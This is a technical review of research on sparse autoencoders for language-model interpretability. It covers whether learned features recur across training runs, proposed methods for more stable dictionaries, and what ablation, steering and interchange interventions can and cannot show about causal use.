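In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect ambiguous subspaces in language models. They examined activations from Llama 3.1 8B for sentences that differ mainly in one continuous concept, such as a temperature, a colour or a day of the week. The activations lay along low-dimensional curved shapes called manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from the centre for "Wednesday" to the centre for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

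An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of atoms that spans the subspace around it, all active at every point. It can also tile the manifold, with each atom covering one stretch, as in the time-of-day example. Neither method fixes a unique set of atoms, because many groups of atoms span the same subspace and the borders between tiles can shift. Bhalla and colleagues conclude from this geometry that different seeds may give different but equally valid dictionaries. They did not test this by retraining SAEs with new seeds.

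Experiments by Bhalla and colleagues show that real SAEs spread manifolds over many features. They trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many features it takes to reconstruct each manifold. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies. They call this dilution, a mixture of spanning and tiling with many partly redundant features. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

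If this is why features fail to return, researchers should compare groups of features across seeds instead of single ones. Atoms in the same group need not point in similar directions, so Bhalla and colleagues find the groups from the features' activity. They use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let *sᵢ* be 1 if feature *i* is active on an input and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

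exp(Σ *Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ* + Σ *hᵢsᵢ*)

where the first sum covers all pairs of features. The numbers *hᵢ* account for how often each feature is active. *Jᵢⱼ* is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they avoid each other, after allowing for the other features. A large value of either sign suggests that two features belong to one manifold, since spanning atoms work together and tiles exclude one another. In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, though Bhalla and colleagues warn that it is unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things.

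A direct test would be to find the group for temperature in several SAEs and check whether the groups span the same subspace with different atoms. The result may not explain the unstable features in GPT-2, because many of them respond to letter patterns, such as words beginning with "wr", which don't look like points on a smooth curve.

### Why features with close neighbours return more often

Lim and colleagues found that atoms with close neighbours were recovered more consistently across runs than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would be forced to find an isolated direction, whereas a crowded region would leave room for rotation. Low coherence guarantees unique codes, which also suggests that an atom with close neighbours should be hard to recover.

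Crowding here is the average cosine similarity between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It predicted stability in Pythia-70M much better than frequency did, with an AUROC (a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance) of 0.816 at *k* = 64. A feature's contribution to reconstruction scored 0.802, and its average strength when active scored 0.780. A classifier that combined these with three other statistics reached 0.869. Crowding was also the best single predictor in GPT-2 Small, but with a lower score of 0.698.

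Crowding and stability are both calculated from cosines between atoms, so the link between them could be an artefact. Lim and colleagues checked this by rotating the second dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, no pair of atoms across the two dictionaries reached a cosine of 0.7, so they labelled the best-matching features as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (0.501).

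Matched features are active on the same tokens, which suggests that crowded features are not just matching neighbours of their true counterparts. Their activity agrees most closely in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, where the median correlation is 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. When Lim and colleagues required matches to agree in activity as well as direction, the combined classifier's score barely changed.

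These results don't contradict the theory. A dictionary can fail the coherence test and still have unique codes. Near-duplicates were very rare in these SAEs, and moderate overlap does little harm. For two atoms with a cosine of 0.5, a small error in the activation vector changes the code by at most about 1.4 times the size of that error. The theory also concerns whether a whole dictionary can be recovered, not which of its atoms are most likely to return.

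Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to represent, while isolated features may be accidents of initialisation. A simpler explanation is that some isolated atoms have hardly been trained. In a random dictionary of this size, an atom's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours would be about 0.15. Training moves atoms towards the directions the data occupy, which brings them closer together, so crowding may partly measure how much training has changed an atom. Consistent with this, the six statistics predicted stability best early in training, with a score of 0.937 after 50 million tokens. Measuring how far each atom moved from its starting point would test this explanation.

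Crowding is also compatible with the finding that unstable atoms fill fewer dimensions. Random directions have a typical cosine of 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.045 in 500, so a drop in rank of this size barely brings atoms closer together. Stable atoms can form tight clusters that are spread over many dimensions. The agreement in activity shows that most stable features match a true counterpart. Lim and colleagues also take it as evidence against the subspace explanation, but that explanation mainly concerns unstable features.

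### Signed features and better encoders

SAE runs can agree with each other without having found structure in the network's activations. An SAE that kept the same random dictionary in every run would be perfectly stable and reveal nothing about the network. A method that raises stability might likewise do so only by biasing every run toward the same arbitrary features.

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE, each added to the one before:

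- Coefficients can be negative. An ordinary SAE often needs two atoms for a direction and its opposite, and this version needs one.
- A penalty pushes atoms that score highly on the same input towards being perpendicular. They call the result an identifiable SAE (iSAE).
- The encoder runs five steps instead of one. Each step uses the previous code to correct the scores, so it can remove interference that a single matrix multiplication leaves in.

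In the table, "code overlap" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs. "Atom similarity" is the average cosine between matched atoms.

| SAE | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: code overlap | Pythia-160M: atom similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
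| Signed TopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| iSAE with five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On the synthetic data, the simple encoder was clearly the obstacle, because with a five-step encoder the error almost disappeared and the runs agreed nearly perfectly. These data almost certainly have only one exact sparse solution, so the runs probably agree because they found the true atoms. When the true atoms formed clusters and so overlapped more, the same SAE did somewhat worse, with an error of 0.040 and a code overlap of 0.873.

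On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder gave the lowest error but also the least agreement. It had the same effect on DINOv2, an image model, where code overlap was 0.356, compared with 0.519 for the TopK SAE. A slow search algorithm applied to the Pythia dictionaries also gave less agreement than the SAEs' own encoders. Simple encoders are therefore unlikely to be the main reason SAEs for real networks disagree.

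Nelson and colleagues blame optimisation for most of the remaining disagreement. That is possible, since training can stop early, as it did in the synthetic experiment by Wang and colleagues. But if the activations allow many good solutions, we would also expect lower error with less agreement, because a more flexible encoder can reach more of those solutions. To separate the two explanations, someone could train many SAEs and check whether those with the lowest loss agree more than the rest. If they do, optimisation is the more likely cause.

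The most stable SAE on Pythia was the signed TopK, which reconstructed slightly worse than the ordinary TopK. The signed SAE removes a real redundancy if opposite directions belong to one concept, such as a scale from cold to hot, but if the network uses them for unrelated concepts, it merges those concepts in every run. The penalty for overlapping atoms could also mislead. If the network's own directions overlap, the penalty would push every run away from them. On Pythia, the penalty reduced overlap between atoms but lowered agreement between the SAEs' own codes from 0.631 to 0.526.

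### Ordered features

An ordinary SAE treats all its features alike. Matryoshka SAEs instead train nested groups, so that a small first group must give a rough reconstruction by itself and each larger group improves on it. Wang and colleagues extend this to single features in their ordered SAE. If *x̂*(*m*) is the reconstruction from only the first *m* features in the dictionary, the loss is

Σ *pₘ*‖*x* − *x̂*(*m*)‖²

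where the weights *pₘ* determine how much each length matters. Early features have to be useful without the later ones, which discourages rotations that would spread their information over the whole dictionary.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, under the spark condition, this loss recovers the true atoms in order of frequency, but their proof doesn't establish that order. Reconstructing a feature that has strength 3 on 10% of inputs reduces the average squared error by 0.9, while reconstructing one that has strength 1 on 20% of inputs reduces it by 0.2, so the loss can favour placing a rarer but stronger feature first.

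In their synthetic test, ordering helped the SAE find real structure, raising its average cosine with the true atoms from 0.48 to 0.81. Agreement between runs rose less, from 0.57 to 0.66. The standard SAEs were more similar to one another than to the true atoms, which suggests that they shared some errors. With ordering, the SAEs matched the true atoms better than they matched one another, as one would expect if different runs missed different atoms.

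The evidence from language models is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, ordered SAEs placed matching features in similar positions, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8, and their early features were more stable than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen groups. But this advantage disappeared between the first 1,024 and 2,048 of the 4,096 features. Over the whole dictionary, both kinds of Matryoshka SAE were more stable than the ordered SAEs.

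Stability can also be misleading. In a further experiment on Pythia-70M, Wang and colleagues trained two ordered SAEs from the same initial weights on different datasets, and their atoms still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. They suspect that this is because later features hardly move from their starting positions, in which case those features would agree despite having learned little.

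Wang and colleagues describe the ordered loss as selecting a canonical basis, and warn that a badly chosen order could suppress equally valid alternatives. In the time-of-day plane, for example, a rule that makes every run choose "midnight", "8 am" and "4 pm" would produce stable labels without making those times special to the network.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related constraint called HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. On GPT-2, it reduced the share of unstable features from 9.8% to 2.8%, while the variance explained fell from 89.2% to 87.6%.

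### Atoms built from the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where atoms can point. They first use *k*-means, a standard clustering method, to summarise the activations of an image model by 32,000 cluster centres. Every atom must then be a weighted average of these centres, with non-negative weights that sum to one, plus a small learned correction:

*D* = *WC* + Λ

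The rows of *D* are the atoms, the rows of *C* are the centres, *W* contains the weights, and Λ contains the corrections. Training adjusts *W* and Λ but leaves *C* fixed.

On DINOv2, matched atoms from different runs of this method had an average cosine of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE, and both explained about 89% of the variance. The method's coherence was also higher, at 0.973 against 0.728, so it is stable without the low coherence that the theory favours.

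Much of this agreement could come from a shared starting point. In the paper's pseudocode, each atom starts exactly at one cluster centre, so if every run uses the same centres, all runs begin with the same dictionary. The ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M show how much a shared start can matter. Repeating the clustering with a new seed for each run, or starting from random weights, would show how much agreement remains without it.

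Fel and colleagues also compared the atoms with known directions and objects, which gives better evidence of real structure. In one test, they took the direction that an image classifier uses for each class and measured its similarity to the closest atom. With 32,000 atoms, the average similarity on a vision transformer was 0.50 for the archetypal SAE and 0.29 for TopK, and on ConvNeXt it was 0.56 and 0.17. But class directions often lie near the average activation for a class, so cluster centres may score well on this test even without further training.

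The other test used collages of four objects, with one SAE feature available for each possible object. Archetypal SAEs detected whether an object was present with 94% to 96% accuracy, TopK SAEs with 81% to 83%, and *k*-means alone with about 77%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of possible objects, so the TopK SAEs did only a little better than this baseline. The archetypal SAE's advantage over *k*-means suggests that it learned more than the clusters it started from.

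All these results come from image models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text activations and could not get them to reconstruct competitively.

### Pooling features and changing the network

Another way to get stable features is to train many SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues went through the atoms from several runs, keeping an atom only if its cosine similarity with every atom already kept was below 0.7. They then estimated how often each remaining atom recurs, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that recurred most often, and trained it on about 2 million tokens.

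The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least frequent atoms did worse than one trained for the same amount of time from random initial weights. On a standard set of SAE tests, the pooled SAE scored slightly better at classifying text with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse on two tests that remove selected features. Weighting the loss more heavily toward low-variance directions also made features more stable, but it made reconstruction much worse.

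Pooling removes features that depend on chance in one run, but not errors that most runs share, such as a "bird" feature that is always inactive on penguins. It may even select for these errors. The pooled SAE is also stable partly because its features were chosen for returning often. A stricter test of stability would be to build two pooled SAEs from separate groups of runs and compare them.

Researchers could also change the network instead of the SAE, by replacing the original activations with a fixed SAE's reconstruction and fine-tuning the network until it performs well with it. Later layers would then depend on the information in the SAE's features, so there would be more reason to treat those features as units of the fine-tuned network, though not of the original one. Fine-tuning with an SAE trained from another seed might produce an equally good network that uses different features.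 The amount of fine-tuning needed could be more informative than the resulting network. If SAEs made from stable features required much less change to the network than equally accurate SAEs made from unstable ones, that would suggest the original network already used something close to the stable features.

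## Causal sufficiency: two meanings and what each requires

A feature that appears in every training run may still play no part in the network's computation. In toy models, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found SAE features that matched the true directions almost exactly but had no causal effect. Finding out whether a network uses a feature requires causal claims, and both meanings of "causal sufficiency" matter for these claims. One meaning is that setting a feature is enough to produce an effect, and the other is that a set of measured variables has no unmeasured common causes.

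### Both meanings in one graph

Let *W* be 1 if a text comes from a French law website and 0 otherwise. *F* and *L* show whether the "French" and "legal text" features are active, and *Y* shows whether the model writes like a lawyer. Suppose that *F* and *L* simply copy *W*, and *Y* copies *L*:

*F* ← *W* → *L* → *Y*

Either kind of sufficiency can hold without the other. If we measure only *F*, *L* and *Y*, then *W* is a hidden common cause of *F* and *L*. Setting *L* to 1 is still enough to make the model write like a lawyer, so *L* is sufficient for *Y*. If we measure *W* as well, no hidden common cause remains, but setting *F* to 1 does not change *Y*.

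In ordinary data, *F* and *Y* always agree, so overlooking *W* can lead to the false conclusion that one causes the other. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that if two variables are dependent and we assume no hidden common causes, one must cause the other. Without that assumption, a third variable could cause both, as *W* does here.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

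Researchers edit SAE features in three main ways:

- **Ablation** sets a feature's coefficient to zero, or to its average.
- **Steering** adds a multiple of the feature's atom to the activation vector.
- An **interchange intervention** runs the network on a second input and copies the feature's coefficient from that run into the run on the first.

In each case, changing feature *i* from *zᵢ* to *zᵢ*′ can take the form

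*x*′ = *x* + (*zᵢ*′ − *zᵢ*)*aᵢ*

This leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn against replacing *x* with an edited reconstruction, because that also removes the error and so mixes the effect of removing it with the effect of the edit. In the shrinkage example, an SAE rebuilt (3, 4) as (2.7, 3.6). Inserting that reconstruction changes the input to later layers even if no feature is edited. With the formula above, ablating "French legal text" gives (0.3, 0.4), and making no edit leaves (3, 4) unchanged.

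If an edit produces the expected effect, the feature is sufficient under the conditions tested. Three other claims need separate tests:

- **Necessity:** the effect would not occur without the feature. The usual test is to ablate the feature on inputs where the effect occurs.
- **Specificity:** changing the feature changes little else. Testing this means measuring behaviours that should stay the same.
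- **Uniqueness:** no other feature or group of features would produce the effect. This is the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out every alternative.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) tests sufficiency and necessity for groups of features. It picks the features that best predict a concept. To test sufficiency, it copies only those features from a second prompt and measures how the output changes. To test necessity, it keeps those features fixed and copies all the others, which should leave the output unchanged if the group is complete.

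### Two features that can replace each other

Suppose one feature detects French from its words and another from its accented letters, and the model answers in French if their coefficients add up to at least 1.

| Word feature | Accent feature | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | English |
| 1 | 0 | French |
| 0 | 1 | French |
| 1 | 1 | French |

On an English text, setting either feature to 1 is enough to get a French answer. On a French text with both features at 1, ablating either one changes nothing. Each feature is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a researcher who only ablated features one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. (If the threshold were 2, each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient alone.)

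Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that it is very common in neural networks, partly because engineers can prune a network heavily without much loss in performance. In a related case, called preemption, one cause stops a backup from acting. Ablating the backup then has no effect unless the researcher first removes the main cause.

An SAE can also make a direction that the network uses look unnecessary. With absorption, a "bird" feature is inactive on penguins, so ablating it there changes nothing. The network may still rely on the bird direction, which the "penguin" atom supplies.

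Ablating features in groups can reveal redundancy, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. An input with 64 active features has 2,016 pairs and about 150 billion groups of ten. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter, unless the researcher has reason to think the feature has no substitutes.

### The right output by the wrong route

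An edit can also produce the expected output through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues, in which each activation vector has three entries. Input A gives (2, 0, 1), input B gives (0, 0, 0), and the output is the sum of the second and third entries. The output is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the third entry accounts for the whole difference. The first entry doesn't affect the output, and the second could but is zero on both inputs.

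Copying A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 into B gives (1, 1, 0), with an output of 1, exactly as for A. The edit copies the difference between A and B in the entry that later layers ignore into the entry that is normally inactive. The third entry, which matters on real inputs, hasn't changed, so the test only appears to show that this direction carries the relevant information.

Copying each entry separately reveals the problem, because the first or second alone gives an output of 0 and the third alone gives 1. An SAE atom could point along the misleading direction and still have a label and an effect on the output that look right.

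The edited vector (1, 1, 0) also differs from both original activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from natural activations, such as changes that later layers ignore, from "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways. Setting a feature to values it takes on real inputs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a combination of feature values can be unusual even when each value is normal.

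### What could be a hidden common cause

Three things could act as hidden common causes in an SAE analysis, or carry the influence of one:

- **Earlier layers.** Something computed at layer 3 could activate a feature at layer 8 and also affect the output by another path. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of activations that predict refusal because an earlier layer represents a different concept that influences both.
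- **Undiscovered features.** A missing feature at an earlier layer can cause several later ones. A missing feature at the same layer can't cause the others there, but it can transmit the effect of some earlier cause to the output.
- **Reconstruction error.** The part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild still reaches later layers. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained with *k* = 64, this was about 11% of the variance.

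Full access to the network removes some of these worries. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a network as a deterministic causal model whose only outside variable is the input, so no other outside factor can affect it, as a patient's unrecorded diet or income might in a medical study. A researcher can record every activation, run the same input again and change one thing. In a standard transformer, everything that earlier layers pass to later ones goes through the residual stream, so recording the stream at one layer, across all tokens, captures every path by which earlier layers can affect the output.

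A list of SAE features can leave out part of the residual stream. Suppose the network represents legal text along (1, 0) and formality along (0, 1), and its output is formal if the second entry is 1. An SAE trained on other data has a feature for legal text but none for formality. A contract gives (1, 1), which the SAE reconstructs as (1, 0), with an error of (0, 1). If contracts are the only formal texts in our data, the legal-text feature predicts formal output perfectly, even though that output depends on the direction the SAE missed.

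Ablating that feature with the error left in place gives (0, 1). The output stays formal, so we can conclude that this feature isn't the cause. If we ablate it inside the reconstruction, we get (0, 0) and an informal output, and we might attribute to the feature an effect that comes from removing the error.

Keeping the error doesn't help if the dictionary contains the wrong unit. An SAE trained on these same contracts would probably learn one atom along (1, 1), since the two concepts always occur together. A researcher might label it "legal text", ablate it, see the output become informal and conclude that legal text controls formality. The edit did cause the change, and no earlier layer confounds it, but the claim about legal text is false. Intervening on a variable can show that it has an effect, but doesn't establish that its label is correct.

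This is an old problem in causal inference. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* examines how inference becomes harder when we describe the same system with a different but equivalent set of variables. For example, if *u* and *v* are independent and have variances of 4 and 1, their sum and difference have a correlation of 0.6, although neither causes the other. "Increase the sum by 1" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify how much of the change goes to *u* and how much to *v*. Every SAE redescribes the activations in this way, and different dictionaries define different interventions.

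Both meanings of sufficiency matter when a researcher has only recorded data. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) gives a method for measuring from such data whether a representation captures more than a spurious correlation. The method works only if the data determine the exact value of the unobserved common cause. The codes of an incomplete dictionary may not determine it, even if the full activations do.

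### Pearl's three levels

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers often make stronger causal claims than their evidence supports. They use Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence at one level isn't enough to answer questions at a higher one. The table applies their example of refusal to a single SAE feature.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
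|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Is the feature more active on prompts the model refuses? | The feature predicts refusal | Whether the model uses it to refuse |
| Intervention | Does setting the feature change how often the model refuses? | The edit changes refusals on the tested prompts | Whether this is the model's usual mechanism, and whether the edit works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Would it have refused if the feature had been active? | The edit would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

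Low reconstruction error, sparse codes and accurate labels are evidence of association. They describe the activations and predict when features are active, but they do not show that later layers use those features. Ablation and steering provide evidence about the effects of intervening on features.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues place counterfactual claims largely out of reach. In Pearl's procedure, one first infers the hidden circumstances of the particular case, then changes the variable, and then works out what would have followed. They argue that ordinary activation patching (copying activations from one run into another) performs only the middle step. For claims about activations, this seems too strict. If the input is the only outside variable, there are no hidden circumstances to infer, and running the same prompt with one activation changed gives the answer directly. (If the model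 samples its output at random, the researcher also has to fix the random numbers.)

Their caution is better justified for claims about concepts. To learn whether the model would have refused "if it had recognised the request as harmful", we need to know which change in the activations corresponds to recognising harm. We can't learn that by rerunning the network, and we can't learn it from an SAE unless its features are the right variables.

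Identifying the features doesn't establish their causal role either. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that the guarantee for sparse shift autoencoders covers only the representation, so the network might represent a recovered concept without ever using it. Showing that the network uses the concept requires an intervention.

### How often claims go beyond the evidence

To estimate how common the mismatch is, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. The language model Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, extracted the claims and assigned each one a level for its method and a level for its wording. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had wording at a higher level than the method (95% confidence interval about 44% to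 63%). Most of these were one level too high, typically patching results described as "the circuit". The rest, 12.4% of all claims, were two levels too high, such as a classifier's accuracy reported as what the model "encodes".

The figure depends heavily on the coding. Seven language models repeated the classification, and their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 itself gave 42% when it used a fixed prompt. Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, which is below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. They also coded hedged claims such as "may encode" as unhedged. Excluding cases that rested only on a conventional verb or the word "the" lowered the rate to 47%.

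The coding rules also conflict with the paper's checklist for other researchers. The rules classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim and interchange interventions as evidence about interventions. The checklist lists "X encodes Y" under association and interchange interventions under counterfactuals. Some of the reported gaps would disappear under the checklist's classification.

The papers were not a random sample, and the breakdown by type of paper has no category for SAEs. The study is reasonable evidence that interpretability papers often use words with a stronger causal reading than their methods support. As the researchers stress, it doesn't show that the papers' findings are wrong or that their authors intended the stronger reading.

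In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether papers state their assumptions. They list four for SAEs: the dictionary recovers the model's own basis, its features are atomic, each feature represents one concept, and together the features include everything causally relevant. None of the ten papers they examined, three of which concerned SAEs or similar methods, had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for 30 more papers, but the coders read only the abstracts and basic details of those, which can hardly show what sections a paper contains.

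### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even a perfect score on a causal test may not rule out other explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, *A* and *B*, is 1.

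They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. To see how one neuron can have two interpretations, suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "*A* or *B*" if we treat 1 and 2 as "on", and "*A* and *B*" if we treat only 2 as "on".

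The second search started from two algorithms for XOR:

- (*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)
- (*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

For each algorithm, they looked for mappings from its intermediate steps to groups of neurons, and tested them with interchange interventions. A mapping passed if copying a group's activations from another input changed the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would change the algorithm's. 159 mappings passed, including some for each algorithm, so the test couldn't determine which algorithm the network used or where its steps took place.

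As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because the network would have to use its neurons more efficiently. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

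These results are strong evidence that passing an interchange test doesn't make an explanation unique, at least in small networks. They are weaker evidence about how much the explanations differ, since many of the 85 circuits may share most of their neurons. The experiments also didn't involve SAEs, and large language models may be more constrained because they perform many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. For SAEs, that would include the reconstruction error.

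### Causal differentiating concepts

Another way to reduce the number of explanations is to use the model's behaviour when learning the features, not just when testing them. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) assumes that switching a model from one kind of behaviour to another often requires changing only one concept.

The main example is a model that predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually outputs yes for lawyers and no for painters. For occupations with middling pay, such as accounting, it outputs yes more often for men than for women. The model's behaviour therefore falls into four classes, depending on occupation and gender.

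A concept differentiates two classes if it meets two conditions. First, for at least one pair of inputs, one from each class, replacing the first input's value of that concept with the second's moves the first input to the second class. Second, for every such pair, replacing the value of any other single concept in the same way leaves the first input outside the second class. For example, gender differentiates men from women with middling occupations, and occupation differentiates the highest-paid from the lowest-paid.

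The method trains a small set of features on the model's last layer with two objectives. The features must predict the class of behaviour, and for each pair of classes, some inputs must differ by a shift in only one feature. The identifiability proof has two matching steps:

1. If the log-odds between classes are linear in the concepts, accurate prediction recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift. The features may still be mixtures.
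2. If every concept also differentiates some pair of classes, the one-feature shifts remove the mixing, which leaves only order and scale undetermined.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on real biographies with Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares their features with those of public SAEs, using the best layer for each SAE result. "Disentanglement" is 1 if each feature captures only one concept, and "informativeness" is 1 if the features together contain all the information about both concepts.

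| Features | Disentanglement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Causal differentiating concepts (2 features) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| SAE, all 32,000 features | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| SAE, the 2 that best predict behaviour | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| SAE, the best feature for each concept | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The SAEs contained nearly all the information but spread it over more than two features. The comparison favours the new method, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, because only that method learned from the classes of behaviour. They also generated the salary judgements from occupation and gender instead of using Llama's own answers. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover two known concepts from Llama's activations, but not that Llama uses them to judge salaries.

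They did use Llama's own behaviour in a study of refusal. The method learned two features, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. Harmful, borderline and harmless prompts differed along one feature at a time with the one-feature constraint, and along both features without it. The study has no known true concepts to compare these features with, and the constraint itself pushes the classes to differ this way, so the separation is only weak evidence that Llama has these two concepts.

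The main assumption could easily fail. If a model refuses only when a request is both harmful and detailed, for instance, we can't use the classes "refuse" and "comply" to tell which concept is which. The method also finds only concepts that matter for the chosen behaviour, so it can't replace a general dictionary.

Despite the method's name, training uses recorded activations without intervening on the network. It assumes that the concepts cause the behaviour. To test that assumption, a researcher could swap one learned feature between two prompts and check whether Llama's answer changes as predicted. Goyal and colleagues leave steering with these features to future work.

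## Intervention experiments on sparse-autoencoder features

The clearest intervention tests use tasks where researchers already know which variables the network relies on. Researchers can then edit those variables directly and check whether editing SAE features works just as well.

### Changing a name in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work traced this ability to a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and identified three variables that matter: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which comes first. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* uses these variables to build a supervised dictionary. Its atom for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where that is true, minus the average on all prompts.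 An SAE has to learn such directions without labels for the variables.

The first test evaluates whole reconstructions rather than single features. The sufficiency part replaces the heads' activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how strongly GPT-2 still prefers the right name. The necessity part keeps only the average activation and the reconstruction error. ReLU SAEs trained on prompts from this task did well on both parts. Those trained on general text did not, so their reconstruction error must have held some of the information that GPT-2 uses for this task.

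The second test changes at most two features, for example by removing one and adding another from a prompt with a different name. An edit is accurate if GPT-2 then predicts the same next word as it does when given the whole activation from the changed prompt. ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but TopK SAEs with *k* = 3 were competitive with it. An SAE with fixed random atoms also did much worse, so the trained atoms were useful for more than spanning the activation space.

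This is good evidence that SAEs can find usable units when their training data and sparsity fit the task. But *k* = 3 matches the number of variables, which a researcher would not normally know. The SAEs also did best when a search picked the features that brought the activation closest to its target, regardless of what they meant. An SAE with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could pass the test by swapping one feature, without separating the variables. The study therefore also measures how much of the original activation each edit removes.

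### Interchange tests and random features

RAVEL is a benchmark that applies interchange interventions to facts. If we copy the right features from "Tokyo" into a prompt about Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. A training procedure chooses which features to copy. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

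The chosen sets can be very large. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, applied the procedure to SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. It selected 12,900 features for a ReLU SAE, 3,654 for a Matryoshka SAE and 2,828 for a TopK SAE. Even the smallest set has more features than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations. Only features active on one of the two cities affect a given edit, but the result still concerns a large set and provides little evidence about any one feature.

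In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits need learned features. They trained SAEs on the same model but kept parts of each SAE random. The table gives RAVEL scores for the BatchTopK versions.

| SAE | What stays random | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | The atoms | 0.57 to 0.62 |
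| Frozen encoder | The encoder weights | 0.63 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each atom keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | Up to 0.78 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that this test cannot distinguish learned features from random ones is too strong for the fully frozen atoms. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail on the first measure and succeed on the second. The SAE with frozen atoms improved on that baseline by between a third and a half as much as the trained SAE did.

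The soft-frozen result is more worrying for SAEs, although training can still add a lot of structure to those atoms. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that point, and in 2,304 dimensions a random start is nearly perpendicular to almost any given direction. But an SAE can match the trained one's scores with substantially different atoms, so a high RAVEL score is weak evidence for the particular atoms in a dictionary.

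Random atoms did much worse in the GPT-2 test, probably because each edit there could change only two features. A large set of random atoms can combine to produce a useful direction even if no single atom is close to it.

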